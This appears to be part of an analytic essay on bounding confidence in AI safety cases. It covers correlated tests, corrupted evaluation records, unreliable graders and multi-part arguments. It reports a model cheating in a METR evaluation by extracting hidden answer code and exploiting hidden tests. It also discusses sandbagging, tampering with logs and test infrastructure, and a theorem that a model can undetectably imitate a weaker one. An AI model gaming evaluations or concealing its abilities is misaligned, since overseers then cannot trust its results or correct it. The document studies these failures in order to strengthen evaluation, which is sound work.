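The calculations so far assume that trials are independent. Two papers by Salako and Zhao drop this assumption. Their model adds one number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If this equals the overall failure rate, the trials are independent, and if it is higher, results tend to come in runs. The assessor states a prior probability that the correlation is positive, without saying how strong it is.

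Their first paper assumes a complete prior for the failure rate. The second, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, requires only a few stated beliefs like those in the 3,000-trial example. With their formula, the table shows what happens in that example if the assessor allows a 1% chance of positive correlation:

| Trials without a failure | Worst-case confidence, independence certain | Worst-case confidence, 1% chance of positive correlation |
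|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 81.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

With this small doubt, confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 4,400 trials and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that any positive probability of positive correlation eventually has this effect if the system cannot be perfect. In the worst case, the 1% falls on systems that just miss the claimed bound and whose trials all have the same result. Such a system has a 0.999 probability of passing every trial, however many are run. A good system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will probably fail in 100,000 trials, so a perfect record eventually favours the bad system. Gunn and colleagues found the same reversal with unanimous witnesses.

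The collapse happens only if the good systems are no better than the goal. If the 0.9 is instead confidence that the system has no faults, confidence keeps rising towards a limit of 98.9%. This limit is the 1/δ ceiling from the single-prior analysis. Bad systems make up 10% of the total, and the correlated 1% is a tenth of them, so δ is about 0.1. The odds of a good system can therefore rise at most tenfold, from 9:1 to 90:1.

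A few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record would. One failure among many successes shows that the trials are not perfectly correlated. This rules out the worst-case explanation for the successes, so confidence can then approach 100%, though only after a great deal of further testing. If the failures are isolated and the prior probability of positive correlation is at least as high as the prior confidence in the engineering goal, worst-case confidence stays at zero regardless of how much testing is done.

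Negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, hardly matters when there are no failures, since a long run of successes is evidence against it. But even a small doubt about positive correlation can greatly weaken the bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that can't be perfect passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000. If they give positive correlation a 0.35% chance, they can be 99% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10. Assuming independence does much less harm when the system may be perfect and the doubt about correlation is small.

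Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes of a misleading run of successes. The tests may be easier than real use, or the oracle, the checker that decides whether each result was correct, may miss failures. Both compromise the evaluation. In the 3,000-trial example, suppose 1% of all systems are bad and have an oracle that never records a failure. The worst-case confidence is again 97.9%, because such an oracle produces almost the same record as a perfectly correlated test.

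### What CBI takes on trust

Standard CBI uses a conservative prior but assumes that the recorded successes are correct. Bishop and colleagues state that the oracle must be perfect and the tests must represent real use. The correlation model relaxes these conditions only for errors that affect whole runs of tests. It does not describe a grader that misses some failures and catches others. Modelling such a grader requires a limit on errors in the records.

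Recent work keeps this assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They find that even cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also note that their model does not cover uncertainty about whether each recorded result is correct.

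This does not solve the main problem for a capability evaluation. If the assessor's only supported belief is that the probability of danger is at most 10%, and the test's error rates are taken as known, the worst posterior after a pass is the base model's 0.23%. Adding the belief that at most half of dangerous models can defeat the pipeline would raise that to the earlier 5.6%. But by CBI's own standard the assessor would need evidence for that limit, and a record of passes can't provide it.

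## Bounding the errors in the test records instead of the prior

An assessor who doubts the recorded test results can assume a maximum number of wrong records, and either keep the stated beliefs about the system or use none.

In the running example, extending 5% contamination from the prior to the test result raised the upper probability of danger from 0.36% to 6.0%, which is one reason to bound the errors in the records instead. A limit on false records is also easier to check than a prior, because it applies to a particular batch of logs, and someone with enough time could count the errors in them.

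Horowitz and Manski (1992) argue in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* that users of robust statistics rely on an upper limit on the share of bad data, whether or not they state it. Knowing that an estimator can withstand a certain share of bad data is useful only to someone who has reason to think the actual share is smaller.

### Contaminated and corrupted sampling

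Suppose an evaluator runs a model on many tasks and records whether it broke a safety rule on each one. Some of the records come from a faulty process. The evaluator can't tell which, but knows that their share is at most λ (lambda). Horowitz and Manski work out what the evaluator can conclude about the true violation rate under two models:

- In **contaminated sampling**, faults are independent of the true outcome. A storage error that garbles one log in twenty at random would fit this model.
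- In **corrupted sampling**, faults may depend on the true outcome in any way. A grader that overlooks exactly those violations that the model conceals would fit this one.

Let q be the recorded violation rate and s the true rate among runs with sound records. Among runs with faulty records, let u be the share that the log shows as violations, and v the share that really were. If the faulty share is exactly λ, then

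recorded rate: q = (1 − λ)s + λu

true rate: r = (1 − λ)s + λv

The evaluator observes q but not s, u or v. Under contaminated sampling, the runs with sound records are a fair sample of all runs, so r = s. The first equation then gives r = (q − λu) ÷ (1 − λ). Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, r lies between (q − λ) ÷ (1 − λ) and q ÷ (1 − λ).

Under corrupted sampling, v is also free. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives r = q + λ(v − u), so r lies between q − λ and q + λ. In both cases, the interval cannot extend below 0 or above 1, and a smaller share of faults gives a narrower interval inside the original one.

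If 1% of runs are logged as violations and λ is 5%, the upper bound is 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05%, under contaminated sampling and 6% under corrupted sampling. In 10,000 runs, that means 100 logged violations and 500 faulty records. If the faulty records are a random selection, the worst case is that all 100 violations are among the 9,500 sound records, for a rate of 100 in 9,500. If the faults can depend on the outcome, all 500 faulty records may be violations logged as clean, which makes 600 violations in 10,000 runs. The lower bound is zero under both models, because all 100 logged violations could be false alarms.

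Horowitz and Manski prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that every value in the interval is consistent with the records and the assumptions, so no analysis of the same records can narrow them without a further assumption.

The assumption of independence has an even larger effect when the log is clean. With no recorded violations, the upper bound under contaminated sampling is zero for any λ below 1, because the reliable records are still a fair sample. Under corrupted sampling, it is λ. Anyone who tampers with a safety record has a reason to alter only the violations, so an assessor worried about tampering needs the corrupted-sampling model.

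The corrupted interval corresponds to a total variation ball of radius λ, centred on the recorded frequencies instead of the base model. Contaminated sampling uses the same formula as epsilon-contamination, but Horowitz and Manski apply it in the other direction. Work in robust statistics usually holds the truth fixed and bounds the possible data. If the true violation rate is 1%, 5% contamination could produce a recorded rate from 0.95% to 5.95%. Horowitz and Manski hold the recorded rate fixed and bound the truth, so with the same contamination, a recorded rate of 1% gives a true rate between 0 and 1.05%. They consider the usual approach more conservative than necessary once the data are in, because it guards against outcomes the data have already ruled out. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), the published version, adds that an analyst can bound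 a population mean under contaminated sampling, even though a few extreme values can move a sample mean arbitrarily far.

These bounds help only when some of the runs are free of faults. If a model sandbags on every task of a capability evaluation, every record mismeasures its ability, so λ is 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 100%.

### Why a larger sample leaves the interval as wide

Horowitz and Manski illustrate their bounds with the US Census Bureau's survey of household incomes in 1989, which covered about 60,000 households. About 4.5% of them gave no interview, and up to 7.6% more gave incomplete answers about income. The Bureau filled the gaps with its own estimates, which made up as many as 12.1% of the figures. In the published data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If the households with missing answers are like the rest, the true share is between 44.8% and 58.6%.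 If they may differ in any way, it is between 39.4% and 63.6%. Surveying 600,000 households with the same rate of missing answers would not narrow either interval.

Horowitz and Manski's intervals do not describe sampling error, the gap between the rate in one sample and the long-run rate of the same process. More data reduces that gap. With 1,000 runs and a recorded rate of 1%, the usual 95% margin adds about 0.6 percentage points to the 6% upper bound. With 100,000 runs it adds 0.06 points, and with ten million it adds 0.006. The 6% stays the same because the evaluator learns more about q from extra runs but nothing about v.

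A Bayesian who puts a prior on u and v gets a single answer, but more data of the same kind cannot correct that prior. Two assessors who disagree about whether faults favour violations will still disagree after ten million runs, even if they agree exactly on the recorded rate.

Reporting the plain 1% avoids taking a position on λ, but Horowitz and Manski argue that without a limit on the errors nobody can tell how far the 1% is from the truth. The recorded rate always lies within both intervals, so the records can never disprove a claim that they contain no errors. Only a different kind of evidence can narrow the interval. For example, carefully marking some of the runs a second time may justify a smaller λ.

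### Errors fixed in advance and errors chosen after seeing the data

Contaminated and corrupted sampling differ in whether a record's chance of being faulty depends on its true outcome. A related distinction in robust statistics is whether the corruption can depend on the whole dataset. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) calls an adversary oblivious if it must choose how to corrupt the data before the data are drawn, and adaptive if it can look at the sample first. With a budget of 5%, an oblivious adversary can replace the true distribution with any other within a total variation distance of 0.05, and the evaluator then samples from the replacement. An adaptive adversary with the same budget can inspect 10,000 genuine records and then rewrite any 500 of them.

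A grader with a fixed blind spot is an oblivious source of error because its rule is settled before the first run. It can still corrupt the data as well as contaminate it, since it may treat violations differently from other runs. A model that can read and edit the finished log is an adaptive source. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) describes a milder source, much like contaminated sampling, which replaces a random selection of records with draws from a distribution fixed in advance.

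For a simple count of violations, the difference between oblivious and adaptive errors hardly matters. Either adversary can hide violations amounting to about 5% of runs, so the 6% bound covers both, apart from sampling error. The difference matters when a conclusion depends on rare patterns in the sample. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating m, the number of equally likely values a source can produce. Roughly √m samples are enough when an oblivious adversary deletes some of the data, but roughly m are needed when the adversary is adaptive. In a small sample, the main evidence about m is how often values repeat, and an adversary that sees the sample can delete the repeats.

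Their main result is that an analyst can largely remove this advantage by collecting a much larger sample and analysing a random part of it. The adversary must then spread its changes without knowing which records will be analysed. But the required sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so an analysis that needs 100 records would need on the order of 100 million, before any other factors. It also grows with the number of values a record can take. For data with infinitely many possible values, *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some problems can be solved when an oblivious adversary adds false records but not when an adaptive one does.

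Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. The standard robust test limits how much any single observation can count as evidence for either distribution. They find that the number of samples needed against an adaptive adversary with budget ε is within a constant factor of the number needed against an oblivious one with a slightly larger budget. An assessor who uses such a test therefore needs only a little extra allowance for a saboteur who has read the log.

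They also construct cases in which a test designed for a given ε fails when the true contamination is very slightly higher. As the sample grows, the sum of the test's two error probabilities approaches 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. These cases use carefully chosen distributions over just three outcomes, and other problems may be less sensitive to this error. But they show that slightly underestimating the share of bad records can make a test useless, and that a large sample can make the problem worse.

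Vallinayagam and colleagues also find that total variation contamination is no harder to deal with, up to a constant factor in the sample size, than additive contamination at twice the level. This is consistent with the gap between 1.05% and 6% because the problems are different. Suppose the evaluator must tell a true violation rate of 1% from one of 6%. If 5% of the records are false additions, a true rate of 1% can be recorded as 5.95%, and a true rate of 6% cannot be recorded as less than 5.7%, so the evaluator may be unable to tell them apart under either model. The gap arises when the evaluator has already seen a recorded rate of 1%. A true rate of 6% could produce that record only if violations had been removed from it, which corrupted sampling allows and contaminated sampling does not.

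Another result from 2026 measures how much damage an adaptive adversary can do to an estimate. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2026), in *Robust Instrumental Variables*, study a method that economists use to estimate causal effects, and let the adversary choose both which records to alter and what to write in them after seeing the clean sample. Their estimator pulls extreme values in before averaging. Its error is of order

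η^(1 − 1/m) + n^(−1/2)

where η is the share of altered records, n is the number of records, and m is larger when extreme values are rarer. They prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate. The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first depends only on the share of altered records and the tails of the data. With η at 1% and m = 2, the first term is 0.1, and the second is already down to 0.1 at 100 records. Constant factors aside, further data of the same kind can then at best halve the error.

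### Graders that miss some failures

A limit on the share of all records that are wrong offers little protection when failures are rare. In the earlier 3,000-trial example, the assessor was 90% confident that the failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000, and a clean record gave at least 99.3% confidence in the developer's weaker claim of 1 in 1,000. A system that just misses that claim would fail about three times in 3,000 trials, or in 0.1% of the records, so even λ = 0.1% would allow a grader to miss every failure. With λ at 5%, a clean record would be compatible with a failure rate of 5%.

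It is more useful to bound the detection rate d, the probability that the pipeline records a failure when one occurs. If there are no false alarms and misses are independent, a system with failure rate x has a recorded failure on each trial with probability dx and a clean record over n trials with probability (1 − dx)ⁿ.

Suppose the assessor knows only that d is between 0.2 and 1, and that it may differ between good and bad systems. To make confidence in the claim as low as possible, an adversary gives the good systems a perfect grader, so that their occasional failures show up, and gives the bad systems the worst grader allowed. The probability of a clean record is then (0.9999)³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.741, for a good system and (1 − 0.2 × 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.549, for a bad one. The worst-case confidence is

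0.9 × 0.741 ÷ (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.549) = 92.4%

Of the 1,000 bad systems in every 10,000, 549 now have a clean record, compared with 50 when the grader caught every failure.

If detection may be zero, all 1,000 bad systems have a clean record and confidence falls to 87.0%. This is below the assessor's initial 90%, so the 3,000 clean trials are evidence against the claim. A clean record is more likely from a bad system whose grader detects nothing than from a good system with a working grader, because the good system sometimes has a recorded failure.

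Confidence can fall below the prior only if the detection rate differs between good and bad systems. If all systems shared a single unknown rate of at least 0.2, the worst-case confidence would be 93.9%. If that rate were zero, the record would be uninformative and confidence would stay at the prior of 90%.

More testing helps only if detection is good enough:

| Lowest detection rate allowed | Worst-case confidence, 3,000 clean trials | Worst-case confidence, 30,000 clean trials |
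|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 96.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| 0 | 87.0% | 30.9% |

The critical detection rate is the ratio of the engineering goal to the claimed bound, here 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.1. At that rate, the worst bad system shows failures exactly as often as a good system at the goal, so no number of trials can separate them. Above 0.1, testing works but requires more trials. With a minimum detection rate of 0.2, the assessor needs about 27,000 clean trials to regain the 99.3%. Below 0.1, each further clean trial lowers the worst-case confidence.

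Graders can be more accurate on some models than on others, so a grader could work well on good systems and badly on bad ones. Many evaluations use one language model to judge another's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored such judges by Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions the gaps were smaller and may have been due to chance.

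As far as the experiment shows, none of these models was trying to deceive the judge, so the variation is ordinary error. It is still large enough that applying a grader's detection rate from one model to another is risky. Fiedler found that using one calibration for two models could even reverse their comparison and give a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

An assessor who wants an interval for d can start with records that humans have also labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many from an automated judge. It restricts the judge's error rates to intervals calculated from the human-labelled set. If humans found ten failures and the judge caught all ten, the paper's standard 75% interval for the detection rate would run from about 83% to 99%.

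Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for a smaller average error, so that interval serves a different purpose from a worst-case bound. They calculate a one in four chance that the true rate lies outside it, and a safety assessor would want a wider interval. The labels also cover only failures that a human can recognise, so a failure concealed from both the human and the judge would not count as a miss.

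Epidemiologists faced a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had to infer the number of infections from tests of uncertain accuracy. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends bounding the test's error rates rather than the probability that a negative result is correct. That probability depends on how common the infection is, so bounding it assumes part of the answer. Likewise, an AI assessor who says that "at least 99% of clean records are genuine" has made an assumption about how often the system fails. The assessor can avoid this by instead bounding the grader's error rate, for example by saying that it catches at least a fifth of failures.

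### Cheating in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a real evaluation produced three very different results from the same runs. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

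METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, each of which depends on an assumption about what the model would have done on those runs without cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed every one of them |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on them as on other tasks of similar length |
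| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported | The model would have completed every one of them, or cheating is part of the ability being measured |

The first and last rows set v, the true success rate on the faulty runs, to 0 and 1, the two extremes of corrupted sampling. Dropping the runs relies on the independence assumption of contaminated sampling, which would fail if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which helps explain why the middle interval is so wide.

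The 95% interval for the first treatment ends at 40 hours, well below the estimates from the other two. Like the sampling margins above, it reflects the limited data under one assumption and doesn't account for that assumption being wrong. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The higher figures are also outside the range its tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

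METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense when a developer claims high performance, because it denies credit for work the model didn't do. For a safety case, it is the least cautious of the three treatments, because lower capability looks safer. An assessor who wants an upper bound on danger has to start from the last row. Even the first row is not a firm lower bound on honest ability, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

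METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than on the disputed runs. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

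METR also found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

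## Whether a whole safety case can carry a number

The bounds so far apply to one claim supported by one evaluation. A full safety case contains many claims, and a decision-maker wants to know how much confidence to place in the top-level claim. Sceptics of expressing that confidence as a probability argue that small doubts add up so quickly that the final number is useless, and that nobody can defend the numbers that go into it.

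### Seven parts at 99.3% each

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried assigning probabilities to a small part of a published safety case template, which argues that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Evaluators can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the claim that the developer will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this one: monitoring detects every such attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days of that, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day.

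Each of the three claims depends on its evidence and on a side-claim that gives the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim. A further side-claim is that the three claims together are enough. All seven of these parts must hold.

Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues followed, has two rules for combining them. The **product rule** multiplies the probabilities of the parts:

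P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The **sum-of-doubts rule** adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Barrett and colleagues first tried illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, along with values for the side-claims. The product rule gave an overall confidence of 20%. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the other rule gave a negative number, which the team rounded up to zero.

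They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. Under either rule, each of the seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3%, because dividing five percentage points of doubt among seven parts leaves about 0.7 points for each. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the parts, and the fragment is only a small piece of the full case. By the same arithmetic, each part of a 70-part case would need about 99.93%.

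The product rule is correct only if the parts fail independently. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum-of-doubts inequality holds without it. If each of the seven parts fails in 71 of 10,000 safety cases, at most 7 × 71 = 497 cases contain a failure, however the failures overlap. The count reaches 497 only if no two parts fail in the same case, and it drops to 71 if all seven always fail together. The true confidence therefore lies between 95% and 99.3%, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives the lower end.

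Some failures in the fragment are likely to overlap. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and the same research. When a claim needs every part to hold, failures with a common cause only make the sum of the doubts about each part more conservative than necessary.

Both rules give more thorough cases lower confidence figures, because each added claim brings some doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, let assessors raise the figure by hand when an argument takes many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems, where decision-makers need it least.

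The inputs are a bigger problem than the rules. An assessor who doubts the monitoring claim has to estimate how likely a new type of attack is to go undetected, but the template relies on monitoring because nobody can describe those attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this difficulty affects frontier AI in general. To obtain probabilities, they propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models act as a panel of experts, making estimates and revising them in light of one another's reasoning. Other people can rerun such a panel and inspect its reasoning, which they can't do with a private judgement. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that producing the numbers may improve a safety case more reliably than the numbers themselves do.

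### When either of two arguments would be enough

A developer might avoid the 99.3% requirement by finding several different arguments for the same claim, each sufficient on its own. Barrett and colleagues raise this possibility, but its success depends mostly on their condition that the arguments rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

Suppose a claim has two such arguments, each with 5% doubt. The claim loses its support only if both fail. If they fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

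If 2 percentage points of each argument's 5% doubt come from a shared cause, such as a model that recognises both tests, that cause defeats both arguments 2% of the time. If the other 3 points in each argument are independent, they coincide about 0.09% of the time, so the total doubt is about 2.1%. If the two arguments always fail together, the total doubt is 5%, and the second argument does not reduce it.

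The next table compares this with a claim that needs both arguments to hold:

| Two arguments, 5% doubt each | Never fail together | Fail independently | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt if the claim needs both | 10% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Doubt if the claim needs only one | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

If two arguments each carry 5% doubt and the claim needs both, an assessor who wrongly assumes their failures are independent makes only a small mistake, reporting 9.75% doubt when the true figure could be 10%. If the claim needs only one of them, the same assumption gives 0.25%, which can understate the doubt by a factor of 20. An assessor who knows nothing about how the failures are related can't report less than 5% in that case.

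Adding more arguments doesn't remove a shared cause of doubt. With the 2 points in common, a third argument of the same kind lowers the doubt only from 2.1% to 2.0%, whereas three independent arguments would leave 0.0125%. A shared cause also produces the 1/δ ceiling on repeated tests. In AI evaluations the obvious shared cause is the pipeline. Results that look separate may depend on the same elicitation team, grader and logs, and they always depend on the same model.

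More elaborate methods can represent such links. A Bayesian belief network uses a conditional probability for each dependence between claims. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor assign belief to a set of claims without dividing it among them, which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Barrett and colleagues think that either might be a better way to assess confidence than the two simple rules, but would need more information and computation. A network could easily include the 2-point shared cause, but someone would still have to supply that figure.

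### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind has published a safety case with this either/or structure. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned. Their case has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to get round oversight) and basic situational awareness (an understanding of itself and its deployment).
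- The model does not have both, because it lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.

The evidence for the second premise comes from tests in which leading models from 2025 passed two of five stealth challenges and three of eleven situational-awareness challenges. The case remains valid for a model that passes fewer than four of the stealth challenges or fewer than nine of the situational-awareness challenges. Phuong and colleagues admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. They describe a model that fails the tests as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but give no probability for this claim.

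If each shortfall carried 5% doubt, an optimistic reader could multiply the two figures to get 0.25%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to. Its six reviewers, led by the 2025 study's first author, spent about four person-months on the case, with little input from Google DeepMind.

The reviewers raised the same doubt about both branches of the argument. A model's poor results might reflect sandbagging, recognition of the tests or weak elicitation, and any one of these could explain both sets of results. Google DeepMind had acknowledged the problem, but in its safety case it did not rule out sandbagging or estimate how much it would matter. The reviewers also called the reasoning circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness could deliberately fail tests of that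 awareness.

The reviewers also reject the either/or structure. A model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities. With 5% independent doubt about each, this change would raise the total doubt from 0.25% to 9.75% on the same test results.

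The number of tests overstates the evidence too. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness challenges test whether a model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose each independent failure doubled the odds that a model lacked the ability. Failing all eleven challenges would then multiply the odds by about 8, rather than by the 2,048 that eleven independent failures would give.

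Better tests would not fix the first premise, that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth being involved. The reviewers cite this as evidence that a mistake by someone with privileged access can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The whole argument depends on this premise, so any doubt about it counts in full against the conclusion.

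For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether the result would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Bayes' rule requires. They considered answering with numbers but used words instead, because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they examined, lacks robust stealth on these particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They did not assess confidence in the case as a whole because too many objections were unresolved.

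The overlap is the weakest of the three reasons, since the sum-of-doubts rule and the 5% worst case hold however the failures are related. Subjectivity is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but an upper limit requires less precision. The third reason is much harder to answer. If a test measures the wrong ability, knowing more about its graders and logs won't help, and the assessor has little evidence for judging how likely this kind of error is.

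A developer who deploys a model on support described only as "weak" has still judged the remaining risk acceptable, but readers can't check that judgement against a threshold or combine it with other doubts. If the developer states a numerical upper limit, even a poor one, readers can at least challenge it.

The reviewers' most general objection is that they know of no way to show sufficiently low failure probabilities by black-box testing alone. Where a failure could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show a probability of around one in a billion. In the earlier example, 3,000 trials without a failure supported a claim of only 1 in 1,000.

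### Evidence from before the final tests

The reviewers argue that no safety case for a system capable of severe harm should depend on tests of the finished product alone. They ask for evidence that results for one version of a model still apply after an update, and for independent checks that nothing has interfered with the test infrastructure. That infrastructure is code, so an internally deployed model might be able to edit it.

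Feakins and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that developers of frontier AI have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation without most of the practice that made it useful. Engineers in those industries start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to start when they are ready to deploy, and present a system as safe because they can't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers rely on design decisions made throughout development, with tests such as those for bird strikes as one step among many, and don't consider an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in testing.

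Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case built only at the end may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. They also criticise the template that the seven-part fragment came from, because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. A probability assigned to that claim would not show that the argument is missing.

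This criticism is compatible with using numbers, and Feakins and colleagues include confidence assessment among the characteristic features of safety cases in other industries. Their criticism also suggests where a developer could find a second argument that doesn't share the pipeline's faults. For example, if developers altered a model's training to limit its knowledge of dangerous weapons, the record of that decision would be evidence about the model's abilities that it could not have produced by sandbagging a test.

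Such evidence is not necessarily independent. The reviewers of the DeepMind case describe how a misaligned model that writes code for its developer could weaken monitoring systems and evaluations through its routine work, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit. If a model also helped to select the training data, the same cause could undermine both arguments. A careful design decision may justify a lower figure for the shared doubt, but there is no obvious way to determine how much lower.

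### Whether tests can show that an ability is missing

The strongest form of the doubt about sandbagging is a theoretical argument from October 2026. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to answer them the same way, so it will fail a test that requires different answers, but a model that can tell them apart can still answer as though it couldn't.

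For example, suppose an evaluator shows a model two programs, one secure and one with a subtle flaw, and the model labels both "secure". The evaluator can't tell from the labels whether the model missed the flaw or detected it and gave the wrong label on purpose. If the model had labelled both programs correctly, and had done the same on many similar pairs, the evaluator could conclude that the model can tell secure programs from flawed ones.

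Mahran proves a general version of this asymmetry. Success on a test can show that a model draws a distinction, but failure shows the opposite only if the model is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can tell the relevant inputs apart. An evaluator who observes only behaviour can't detect that a model is exactly imitating a weaker one, and harder tasks or more elaborate prompting don't help as long as the imitation remains exact. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model's cooperation if it argues from behavioural tests alone that the model lacks an ability.

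The proof has several assumptions, and some of them limit its practical force:

- The model answers each input afresh, with nothing carried over from earlier tests. Agents with memory are outside the main results.
- A suitable way of answering has to exist, but the model may be unable to find or compute it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, it would have to know how that model behaves.
- The theorem is about telling inputs apart, which an ability requires but which does not guarantee it. A model might see every relevant difference and still honestly fail the task.
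- The evaluator sees only behaviour. System logs or readings of the model's internal activity might reveal the imitation if the model doesn't control them. Even then, a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't prove that the model fails to distinguish them.

The theorem therefore shows that behavioural tests alone can't prove that an ability is absent, but not that real models can hide their abilities this well or that they often do.

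A safety case that gives a probability doesn't need proof and can state its assumption about cooperation as a number. An upper limit on δ, the compromise rate given danger, limits how often a dangerous model conceals its ability and how often an honest error lets it pass. With no assumption about cooperation, δ may be as high as 1, and a pass can't lower the upper probability of danger below the prior, which agrees with Mahran's conclusion. Any limit on δ much below 1 makes the test informative again. Critics can examine and dispute this limit, which replaces an unstated yes-or-no assumption.

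Even a defensible limit on δ may leave too much doubt for a whole case. If δ could be as high as 0.5, the single claim in the running example would carry up to 5.6% doubt, as calculated earlier. That is more than the 5% Barrett and colleagues allowed for all seven parts of their fragment. If δ were at most 0.05, the claim would use 0.80 percentage points of that 5%, slightly more than an equal one-seventh share of 0.71. The probability would also apply only to the claim as tested. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a statistical guarantee from testing covers a system's behaviour during the assessment, not after it.

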